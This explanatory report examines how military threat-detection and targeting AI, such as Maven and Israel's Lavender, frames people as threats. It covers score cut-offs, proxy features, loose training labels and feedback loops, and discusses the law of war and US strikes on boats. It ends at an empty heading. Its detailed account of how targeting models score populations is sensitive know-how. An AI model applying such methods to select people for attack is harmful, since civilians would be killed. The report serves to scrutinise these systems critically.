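# Adversarial framing in military threat-detection and targeting AI, and how well the safeguards work

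## What targeting AI does and what adversarial framing means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find people and things they may attack. The software searches drone video for vehicles and weapons, matches phone records with locations, ranks people or buildings by their suspected links to an enemy, and proposes which aircraft or missile to send. Some weapons pick their own targets once a soldier has switched them on. All these systems sort sensor data by its relation to an enemy, and sorting errors can get civilians killed.

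Adversarial framing means building a threat-detection or targeting system around the division between one's own side and an enemy, so that it first assesses anything it detects as a possible threat. This framing is easy to overlook because the software is meant to find enemies.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), the US military's main AI platform for combining intelligence and preparing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could watch. Early on, according to an article on Lawfare, a colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who directed the project, paid a startup $120,000 for a model that could put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. When the team fielded algorithms in Somalia, special operators found them useless and disconnected them. Every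 US service now uses Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to every Marine Corps command. It also reports that officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

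### From sensor to strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. Military doctrines divide this work differently. Végh (2015) lists six phases in the US cycle, while Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several doctrines into four: setting objectives, identifying and listing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the result. When judging AI, it helps to divide the middle phases further, for seven steps in all: detect, identify, nominate, verify, approve, attack, and assess. Soldiers call the process from detection to destruction the "kill chain", and Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, writes that Maven has vastly accelerated it.

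Detection means noticing that something is there. In Maven, computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each potential target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources. Identification, the next step, means naming the object in the box, such as a launcher or a lorry. A human analyst can check the name the model proposed.

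"Positive identification" means that a force is satisfied that a thing is what the force takes it to be. Allies differ over when that has to happen. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy accepts leaving positive identification until the execution phase only for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets found too late to include in a plan. The force also has less time to check these targets.

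Nominating a target means putting it on a list of candidates. Software can do this by comparing a person's habits and movements with those of people already under suspicion and flagging the ones who match. Language models are a more recent addition. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the agency that handles US satellite intelligence, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they help analysts find patterns across thousands of detections and interpret an adversary's intent. The second task assumes that an adversary is present.

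Verification checks the nomination against other intelligence and against the no-strike list, a register of protected places and other entities. The list protects only what someone has entered on it. Germany put on record in NATO's doctrine that entities may be listed for policy as well as legal reasons. AI may help at this step too, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure so that planners can better estimate the damage around a target.

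A commander then approves or refuses the strike. Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user can order the attack and watch its effects on the same screen. The last step is to assess the damage, again with software that can compare images.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence concerns speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This comparison doesn't measure how often the yellow boxes marked the wrong thing, or how often a reviewer noticed.

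### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the software on this path is decision support, which finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It works only at the execution stage, whereas decision-support systems can work at nearly every stage. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI, and some definitions include landmines.

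Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack that person unless something intervenes. The same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes the result and acts on it, so much depends on whether users can challenge the system's output. With an autonomous weapon, people make the important choices before it encounters any particular target, when they set the target types, area and duration.

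The line between them can move. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile system, in which an operator decides whether to engage in manual mode, but the system engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe another mixed case, "last-mile" autonomy, in which a human chooses the target and the weapon finishes the attack alone if jamming cuts the radio link. They also show how little public information a buyer or legislator may have about such a weapon. For example, the maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames, which is roughly four to nine hours of video.

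The word "support" can also be misleading. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) keep the term because it is widely used, but warn that it presumes these systems benefit human judgement, when they sometimes undermine it.

### Labels, scores and cut-offs

Older military software followed rules that a programmer wrote, such as a formula for calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Much of the newer software consists of classifiers, which learn from examples. A classifier takes a description of something, such as the pixels of an image or a person's phone records, and sorts it into a category. Each example it learns from has a label that someone has attached, such as "tank" or "not tank". Training adjusts the classifier until its answers fit the labels as closely as it can, so it learns what a tank is only from what the labellers called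 a tank. It then applies the same pattern to new cases.

The classifier usually gives each new case a score, often between 0 and 1. A high score means the case resembles the examples with that label. Users can treat a score of 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance of being right only if a comparison of past scores with known outcomes supports that reading.

Someone must also choose a cut-off, the score above which the system flags a person or object. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 10,000 men in a district. It flags 50 of them at a cut-off of 0.9 and 600 at 0.7, though nothing about the additional 550 men has changed. Lowering the cut-off misses fewer fighters but may also flag more civilians, and no cut-off eliminates both errors unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

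Detecting a tank and scoring a person as a fighter can use the same mathematics, but they rest on very different evidence. U.S. Air Force doctrine separates a target's physical features, which the senses or a sensor can pick up, from its functional features, meaning what it does for the enemy. The Air Force acknowledges that functional features are "often hard to discern" and that reaching plausible conclusions about them can involve speculation. A tank's shape is physical, so a second analyst can look at the image again and disagree. Membership of an armed group is not a physical feature, so a system that scores people for it has to use a proxy, a measurable feature such as a type of phone use that stands in for the membership nobody observed.

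Two Israeli systems illustrate the difference. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender as scoring people and Gospel as evaluating buildings, tunnels and other structures. Yet Gospel also draws on the movements and behaviour of large groups of people, and whether a house is a military target can depend entirely on a guess about who uses it. A supplier's assurance that a system "only" finds objects therefore does not rule out that it relies on judgements about people.

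### Three legal duties

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, sets the standard for targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes three main rules for an attack. Distinction requires an attacker to distinguish fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

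None of these rules divides people into "us" and "them". A shopkeeper in an enemy town, for example, keeps full protection. When there is doubt, the law also requires presuming that a person or object is civilian. A system with an adversarial frame starts from the opposite presumption, so its operator has to apply the legal one.

### Adversarial framing and its neighbours

Adversarial framing comes from the choices of the people who commission, build and use a system. It therefore needs no tampering by an enemy, unlike adversarial examples and data poisoning. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model, for instance by painting a pattern on a vehicle so that a detector overlooks it. In data poisoning, an opponent corrupts the data a system learns from.

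Researchers seldom use the term "adversarial framing". They mostly discuss the matter under "bias", "target profiles" (the sets of features by which a system or a force recognises something as a target) and "assumptions about enemy traits". Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe two ways such assumptions cause harm. First, the system may mistake civilians for threats. This can happen when a designer treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them too, or treats a group of men with rifles as a target where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. Second, the system may fail to detect civilians. If its training data include too few people in wheelchairs, for example, it may leave them out of its estimate of who is near a target, and the commander then weighs proportionality using a wrong count.

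"Bias" has two meanings in this literature. In the neutral sense that Blanchard and Bruun (2024) describe in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London, which may be what its owner wants. In the other sense, bias is unfair by definition. For policy purposes, they suggest an account of this second kind, in which a biased system's performance differs unjustifiably by characteristics such as race, gender or class. Adversarial framing overlaps with this kind of bias but also includes other cases. For example, a profile that flags everyone who comes near a suspected rocket store might treat men and women, rich and poor, alike and still mark the neighbours as enemies.

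A military system has to look for enemies, because an army that cannot tell them from anyone else will neither win nor spare civilians. Doing so is lawful, and a good detector may protect people whom a frightened soldier would have shot. Adversarial framing becomes a problem when the system has no adequate way to register that someone is *not* a threat, or when nobody measures how often it gets this wrong.

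### Where the frame enters

Blanchard and Bruun's 2024 paper traces bias to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to use. Looking at four points is more practical for adversarial framing, because different people may be responsible for each and their choices would appear in different records.

Someone first has to choose the categories a targeting system will detect. "Tank" is a fairly safe category, but "suspicious gathering" and "military-age male" depend on assumptions about the enemy. If a category is wrong, better data won't fix it.

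The data then provide examples of the category. If the labelled churches are all Western in style, a system meant to recognise protected buildings may miss places of worship that look different. Bruun and Bo recommend data that represent the local population, but acknowledge that this means more surveillance of that population.

Whoever sets the cut-off for flagging a person decides how much doubt the force will tolerate. Lowering it means the force misses fewer fighters but endangers more civilians, so the choice is more than a technical one, though it can look like a technical setting. An officer under pressure to produce targets has a reason to lower it.

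Finally, the user sees the result as a yellow box or a name on a ranked list. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to accept them. This effect is separate from automation bias, the habit of following a machine's wrong advice when one could have known it was wrong.

### Questions to put to a system

Anyone who has to judge a targeting system can take the questions in this order:

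1. Whom do its categories count as a threat, and who wrote them?
2. Which data, labels and proxies produce the scores, and who sets the cut-off?
3. If a language model advises commanders, does it lean towards hostile readings and escalation?
4. Who tested the system before use, under what conditions, and what did the legal review cover?
5. Do the people who approve targets catch its errors?
6. After a strike such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, which safeguard could have stopped the attack?
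7. What do national policies and proposed treaties require, and what binds anyone to them?
8. Which uses does the company that supplies the model forbid, and can it enforce the ban against a government?
9. Does civilian harm fall where forces use such systems?
10. Which safeguards have evidence behind them, and which rest on hope?

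## Who counts as a threat

A targeting system can sort people only into the categories it is given, so the categories are the first thing to check. Before seeing any data or test results, a reviewer can compare the labels in the software, and in the orders of the force that uses it, with the classes in the law of war. A label that matches no legal class is a warning sign, because nobody may attack a person based on that label alone.

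### Legal and operational categories

In a war between states, combatants are roughly the members of the armed forces. The other side may attack them at any time unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt or ill to fight. The ICRC's glossary entry *Civilian person* defines civilians as everyone except members of the armed forces and people who join a levée en masse, a spontaneous rising against an invader. For wars that involve non-state armed groups, it defines them as everyone except members of state forces and of organised armed groups.

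The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that civilians who join in the fighting lose their protection while they do so but remain civilians. The rule comes from the two Additional Protocols of 1977, which supplement the Geneva Conventions. A farmer who fights at night is the standard hard case. The ICRC (2006) pointed out that neither the Conventions nor the Protocols define which conduct counts as direct participation, and it has since published its own guidance. The ICRC considers members of an armed group civilians unless they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that fighting is their lasting role, so a group's bookkeeper would still be a civilian.

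*When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) describes a separate test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. The law also protects some people who belong to the armed forces, including medics, chaplains and the wounded.

These legal classes depend on whether a person belongs to a fighting force, what function they perform, or what they are doing at the time. The labels that armed forces and their software use often depend on something easier to observe.

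| Operational label | What typically puts someone under it | Nearest legal class | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | An order that names a force as hostile, or behaviour that looks like an attack | Combatant, or civilian taking a direct part | Whether the person has surrendered or stopped taking part |
| Affiliated | A link to a listed group | Member of an armed group | What the person does for the group, if anything |
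| Suspicious | Behaviour that an analyst or a model did not expect | None | Innocent explanations |
| Military-aged male | Sex and apparent age | None | Membership, function and conduct |

Such labels have legitimate uses. An analyst with one drone and forty vehicles has to decide which vehicle to follow, and "suspicious" is a fair reason to look again. Harm becomes likely when the force starts using a label meant for surveillance to decide whom to attack.

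### What the law requires in case of doubt

Under Article 50(1) of the First Additional Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) similarly requires an attacker who is in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house, school or place of worship, to presume that the enemy is not using it for military action. Lawyers call these rules the presumption of civilian status but disagree about how broadly it applies.

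The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though 177 states have. In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon denied that any such presumption existed in customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. It argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would reward fighters who hide among civilians. It reversed its position in 2023, and under the revised text commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon also added a section on the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

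In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), two law professors at West Point, the US Army's academy, criticise the reversal. They note that the Protocol's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on persons because they wanted less legalistic wording that a soldier could apply. The rule applies only when there is doubt. Britain limits it to "substantial doubt", and Norway weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The professors fear that a universal presumption will make soldiers hesitate under fire.

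Their narrower reading is harder to apply to software than to soldiers, because a classifier produces only a score and can't feel doubt. Someone has to decide in advance which scores count as doubt. If nobody does, and the screen shows only "enemy", the user may feel no doubt either. The manual's 2023 wording is easier to build into a system because it makes "civilian" the default and requires evidence for any other classification.

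Neither reading can work in a system whose only labels are "friend" and "enemy". Suppose a system recognises its own side's vehicles by a radio signal and labels all others "enemy". A baker's van carries no transmitter, so the system labels it "enemy" without anyone having judged whether it is. A classifier trained on examples of friendly and enemy vehicles has the same defect, though less obviously. It might score the van 0.3 for "friend" and 0.7 for "enemy". Both labels are wrong, and the 0.7 means only that the van looks more like the enemy examples than the friendly ones.

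A third category, "civilian", with its own training examples, would give the system a label that fits the baker. An "unknown" result would also work, provided that the force treats unknowns as civilian. A reviewer should therefore ask for the complete list of a system's outputs and what happens to a person who fits none of them.

### Civilians taken for threats, and civilians not seen

Even a system with a civilian category can put people in the wrong category or fail to detect them. Bruun and Bo explain in more detail how both errors can cause harm in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In February 2025 the institute brought 15 experts from government, industry, academia, civil society and the ICRC to Stockholm to work through hypothetical cases, so the examples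 show how such errors could arise but not how often they do.

In the examples of prepaid phone cards and groups of armed men, a designer treats something fighters do as a sign of being a fighter, although civilians do it too. A learning system can also pick up associations the designer never intended. For example, if the data contain few people with sensory, intellectual or psychosocial impairments, the system may classify shouting, or a failure to respond, as hostile. A deaf man who keeps walking after a warning would be at risk.

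The workshop considered two loitering munitions that target buildings. These weapons circle over an area until they find a target. One searched for weapons depots and the other for temporary command posts, both using features such as shape, layout and building materials. The participants thought the search for command posts was more prone to bias. A weapons depot is military by nature, but a house becomes a command post only because of how people use it, so the system has to interpret their movements. It could mistake worshippers for officers arriving at a headquarters.

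Another hypothetical munition would not fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. Surrender is also rare in recorded data, so a model has few examples to learn from. The participants broadly agreed that a force could not lawfully use such a weapon against people if the weapon failed to recognize local ways of surrendering.

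In the second route to harm, a system fails to detect civilians at all. It can miss people in wheelchairs, for example, and it will miss people without phones if it estimates civilian presence from phone activity. According to figures that SIPRI cites, the share of people with disabilities in a population can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, so data from before the war will undercount them.

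Civilians whom a system fails to detect can be killed in a strike on a nearby target, even though nobody selected them as targets. If the software counts 4 civilians around a building where there are 12, a commander may approve a strike that the true number would have ruled out as disproportionate. A low rate of false alarms therefore does not prove that a system protects civilians, because a test for civilians wrongly flagged as threats will not reveal those the system failed to detect. Data that match the local population may reduce both errors, but testers have to check for each separately.

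### Fighters without uniforms

A uniform makes it easier to tell an enemy state's fighters from civilians because it is a marking that a camera can see. Many armed groups don't wear uniforms, and the legal status of combatant does not exist in conflicts with such groups, so a force has to judge people by their behaviour and function. The ICRC's casebook on the law of war raises the problem that, if everyone who is not a combatant is a civilian, the enemy in many such wars consists entirely of civilians.

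Designers have to build a target profile from assumptions about how fighters behave, and even a profile based on a good assumption can flag mostly civilians. In a hypothetical town with 10,000 men of fighting age, 200 belong to an armed group. Nine in ten of the fighters carry weapons and move in groups, but so do one in twenty of the other men, who hunt or guard their herds. A system that flags armed men in groups would pick out 180 fighters and 490 civilians, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be civilians.

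Lawyers disagree about whether such a profile is lawful. Some whom SIPRI consulted thought very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty of distinction, which they believe requires judging the individual in context. Others thought the law gives forces wide discretion over their profiles. According to SIPRI, that discretion does not extend to unreasonable criteria that lead to foreseeable and systematic errors. A force would have a weak defence if it claimed that it did not foresee the errors because it never measured them, since a negligent failure to take reasonable care can breach the duty of precautions even when nobody intended harm.

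### Are civilians a leftover class?

Critics of adversarial framing can make a more general case, that the trouble lies in sorting people by enmity at all. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. A force commissions a targeting system to find enemies, so its designers describe enemies by features that sensors can pick up.
2. The designers do not describe civilians. A civilian is whoever lacks the enemy's features.
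3. Nothing that a person does can therefore count as evidence of being a civilian. It can only fail to count as evidence of being an enemy.
4. Where fighters wear no uniform, much of what they do is also what their neighbours do.
5. Civilians who live as fighters do will therefore end up in the enemy class, and the system has no means of getting them out.

The law also defines civilians by what they are not, so the second step cannot be the fault by itself. But the law treats everyone as a civilian by default, and continues to do so if there is any doubt. A detector that labels people "enemy" or "not enemy" can imitate this if its cut-off for "enemy" is high enough. It departs from the law when the cut-off is low or when missing information counts against a person.

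The argument depends mostly on its third step, which holds for a profile that lists only enemy traits but may not hold for a classifier trained on many examples of civilian life. Such a classifier could lower a driver's score because of a daily school run. The fourth step is an empirical claim, and it is hard to deny in wars against groups that don't wear uniforms.

Sorting people by enmity is not wrong in itself, since, as defenders of these systems can point out, the principle of distinction requires an attacker to identify the enemy. But that does not justify every way of doing it. One force might define an enemy as a person with a combat role whom two independent sources have confirmed, while another accepts anybody with a connection to a listed group. Both divide the world into "us" and "them", but the looser definition exposes far more civilians to attack. The fault is therefore usually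 in the definition of "enemy". The system with only "friend" and "enemy" is an exception, because it has no category for civilians, however carefully "enemy" is defined.

A force can also describe civilians directly. The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which began in 2022, employed staff to map what planners call the civilian environment and to update no-strike lists. By March 2026 about 90 per cent of the programme was gone, former staff told the news organisation ProPublica. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, cut the programme against the advice of senior officers, and that the Pentagon may partly restore it.

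### Race, gender and adverse distinction

SIPRI defines bias in military AI as unintended. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, warns that someone might also deliberately program a system to target people with particular markers or identities. Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, cites "signature strikes", in which US drones attacked people for their observed patterns of behaviour without substantial intelligence on who they were. Developers could program such patterns into an AI system.

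Acheson's second example is Lavender, for which Israeli officers reportedly defined "Hamas operative" loosely. Acheson says the checks on Lavender treated all men as militants, and regards this as a form of gender-based violence. Racial bias can come from data as well as intent. SIPRI notes that skewed media reporting has left more pictures of dark-skinned than of white-skinned terrorists online, so a model trained on them may more readily classify black people as threats.

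Much of this evidence comes from drone warfare and civilian software, and Acheson gives no measured error rates by race or sex for a military system. But the objection to "military-aged male" doesn't depend on such measurements. In the imaginary town, selecting by sex and age alone would flag all 10,000 men to find 200 fighters, and 98 of every 100 men flagged would be civilians. Being male may be one weak clue among others. Blanchard and Bruun note that, well before the current debate about AI, scholars were studying the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets.

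The law of war's ban on adverse distinction seems to fit these complaints. It forbids treating people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex, political opinion, birth or a similar criterion. It covers both direct discrimination, such as denying food to some prisoners because of their sexual orientation, and indirect discrimination, such as serving all prisoners the same meals regardless of religious dietary rules. The ban clearly protects people whom a party to the conflict holds in its power, but whether it also governs the choice of targets is disputed.

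Those who say the ban applies to the means and methods of warfare can cite the ICRC's study of customary law, which applies it to humanitarian law generally, and the French and Canadian military manuals, which recognise the rule. But the part of the First Protocol that regulates means and methods contains no such explicit ban. Few states have taken a position, and SIPRI treats the question as open.

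Whether the ban applies affects what a lawyer would have to prove. Suppose a system regularly misses half the members of a minority when it counts the civilians near a target. Under the rule of proportionality, a lawyer must show that the civilian harm a commander could reasonably expect from a particular strike was excessive, and perhaps no single strike would meet that standard. If the ban applied, the pattern across many strikes could itself be a violation. SIPRI describes a four-part test for such a violation: the treatment is unfavourable, others in a comparable situation fare better, the difference follows an identifiable characteristic, and it has no objective and reasonable justification. A comparison of detection rates between groups would provide much of the evidence for the first three parts, and governments would presumably contest the fourth.

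States that say the ban does not apply to targeting still have a duty of constant care towards all civilians, so they have reason to compare those detection rates even if they are right about the ban.

### Broader US target categories in 2025 and 2026

A government can also widen who counts as an enemy by issuing an order, without changing any software. In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to strike outside conventional battlefields, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth confirmed the story. Under President Biden, air strikes had typically focused on the leaders of terrorist groups. A senior defence official acknowledged to CBS that a wider choice of targets and a lower threshold raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

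CBS contrasts this with the rules for drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, which a leaked study describes. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the person belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and there could be no contradictory intelligence. It was unclear whether the new directive kept these conditions.

In March 2026 more than a dozen current and former national security staff, nearly all speaking anonymously, told ProPublica that President Trump and his aides had broadened target categories, lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and inflated threat assessments. Their account fits the directive, but outsiders cannot tell how many more people the new categories cover without the wording of both the old and new ones.

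The US began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific on 2 September 2025. Officials told the US news site The Intercept (2025) that Hegseth had ordered special operations forces to sink suspected drug boats and kill their crews. The administration says the attacks are part of an armed conflict with "designated terrorist organizations" (DTOs). That phrase has no clear definition, as The Intercept noted, and the list of groups is secret.

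The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025) quotes Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who calls the strikes murder, on a classified briefing by Pentagon officials. She said the officials told her they did not need to identify the people on board: "They just need to show a connection to a DTO or affiliate." The officials also said they lacked the evidence to hold or try the survivors of one attack, and some of those present wondered whether the government now needs more evidence to detain a person than to kill one. In a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, briefers used terms from the earlier drone wars, "target signature" and "enemy combatants", and acknowledged that they did not know the names of the dead.

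The strikes had killed 221 people in 63 attacks by 14 July 2026, according to *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that considers the campaign illegal. US Southern Command, which runs the operation, told the Pentagon's inspector general that it could not publicly describe how it chooses between a lethal strike and an ordinary interception. The government defends each strike as protecting the homeland, and Southern Command calls the dead "narco-terrorists" in an official account.

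The category has two separate legal problems. First, the law forum Just Security explains that an armed conflict with a non-state group requires organised parties and a certain intensity of fighting, and that even violent crime does not qualify. Without an armed conflict, the law of war makes no one on those boats a lawful target for the United States. Second, even if there were one, a "connection" to an "affiliate" would fall well short of membership of an armed group or direct participation in hostilities.

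The first boat strike killed at least ten people, whereas almost all later strikes killed between one and four. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (The Intercept, June 2026) reported that an official admitted the dead may have included victims of human trafficking. People being trafficked by a smuggling gang are connected to it, so a model that learned to find "affiliates" under so loose a definition could flag them and score the result as correct.

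## How data and scores turn people into suspects

Software needs examples to identify "affiliates" or "operatives". A force supplies records of people it already believes to be members of an armed group, and a model scores the whole population by resemblance to them. This is meant to find fighters unknown to analysts, but it also picks out people who are related to fighters, work alongside them or happen to use their phones in the same way.

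There is more public evidence about Lavender than about any other case. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists that it marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of their account.

### From known members to a whole population

In February 2023, eight months before the war, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said Israel first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

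Specialists call the method positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier needs labelled examples of both militants and civilians, but an intelligence service with a list of confirmed militants seldom has a list of people it has cleared. So the developers label the known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled group is mostly civilians but also includes the militants the service hopes to find. The model learns which features are more common among the known militants and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble that group.

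The features come from surveillance. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview about it, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak lists phone locations, video footage, payments and family ties among the data that Israel can combine. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine" and suggests features that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. All of these features are proxies, and some become less reliable just when the force needs them, because civilians also lose their phones and flee their homes in a war.

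To turn a score for likeness to known militants into a probability of membership, the service has to guess what share of all militants it knows about, because it cannot count the ones it hasn't found. Suppose that 8 per cent of the people with a certain set of features are on the list of known militants. If the service knows one militant in five, the true share of militants among people with those features is five times as high, or 40 per cent. If it knows only one in ten, the true share is 80 per cent.

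This conversion also assumes that the known militants are a fair sample of all militants. A senior officer told the journalist Yuval Abraham (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, the known militants were probably more senior than the people the army wanted to find, and their phone records may be a poor guide to those of junior operatives.

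### Loose labels, association and feedback

A model learns from whatever examples it is given, including people wrongly labelled as militants. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers, in the training data. The source objected on moral grounds, and also because a model that has learned to treat civil defence workers' communication patterns as signs of militancy is more likely to flag other civilians who communicate in the same way.

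Loose labels can also make a system look more accurate in tests. Suppose analysts check 100 people whom a system has flagged and find 70 fighters, 20 civil defence workers and 10 people with no connection to the group. If "operative" means a fighter, the system was right 70 times. If the word also covers civil defence workers, the system was right 90 times, and the 20 rescuers it put in danger count as correct results. An accuracy figure means little without the testers' definition of the label.

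Human Rights Watch sees a similar risk in Israel's legal definitions. In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. No public evidence shows that developers used these definitions to train Lavender, but a model trained on them would learn to find activists.

Links between people widen the class of suspects further. If an intelligence service knows 1,000 militants with 100 phone contacts each, and half of those entries are duplicates, 50,000 people have a direct link to a militant. Many links in Gaza had an ordinary explanation, because Hamas also ran the government. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender mistakenly flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using an operative's former phone.

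The system's own results can add more wrong examples to its training data. Suppose it begins with 1,000 correct examples and flags 1,000 new people, of whom 900 are fighters. The force attacks all 1,000 and records them as dead militants, and the developers later add them to the training data. Of the 2,000 examples, 100 are then wrong. If most of those 100 were civil defence workers, the next version will treat their habits as stronger evidence of militancy and flag more of their colleagues. The people killed can't dispute how they were recorded, and nobody looks into the fighters the system missed.

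No public evidence shows that Israel trained Lavender on people it had struck. Developers can guard against this by recording where each label came from and leaving out of the training data anyone whose only evidence is an earlier score or a strike report. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the IDF says it assesses the results of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and that these assessments have prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents. In its statement, the IDF does not say whether it uses the findings to correct the data.

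### How officers say they used Lavender

Abraham's account comes from six intelligence officers who served in the war and spoke anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces the article, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call first published.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army used the term "human target" only for senior operatives, whom it might kill at home with civilians around. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one and find out where he lived and when he was home. That was feasible for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. It now had to identify tens of thousands of people, far too many for analysts to investigate one at a time.

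Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. About two weeks into the war, analysts manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They found it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army approved its general use. After that, the sources said, officers had to treat its selections much like orders and were not required to look at the raw intelligence behind them.

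A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The check could reveal that a militant's wife had taken over his phone, but not that he had given it to his brother or son. B. said this error was common. A separate assessment of the expected harm to other civilians followed. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

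On days without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more. The figure of 37,000 was the peak, and the number varied with how broadly the army defined an operative at the time. When the definition was broad, the machine flagged "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", who in B.'s view did not really endanger soldiers.

Other evidence supports the claim of pressure from above. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, it said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of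 2014. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the additional targets. The numbers fit that argument, but they don't show how many targets came from Lavender.

Some of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in wartime. B.'s point is worth testing, since angry and exhausted people make mistakes too. That would require the error rate of analysts working without Lavender on the same kind of target, which nobody has published.

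### From a name to a house

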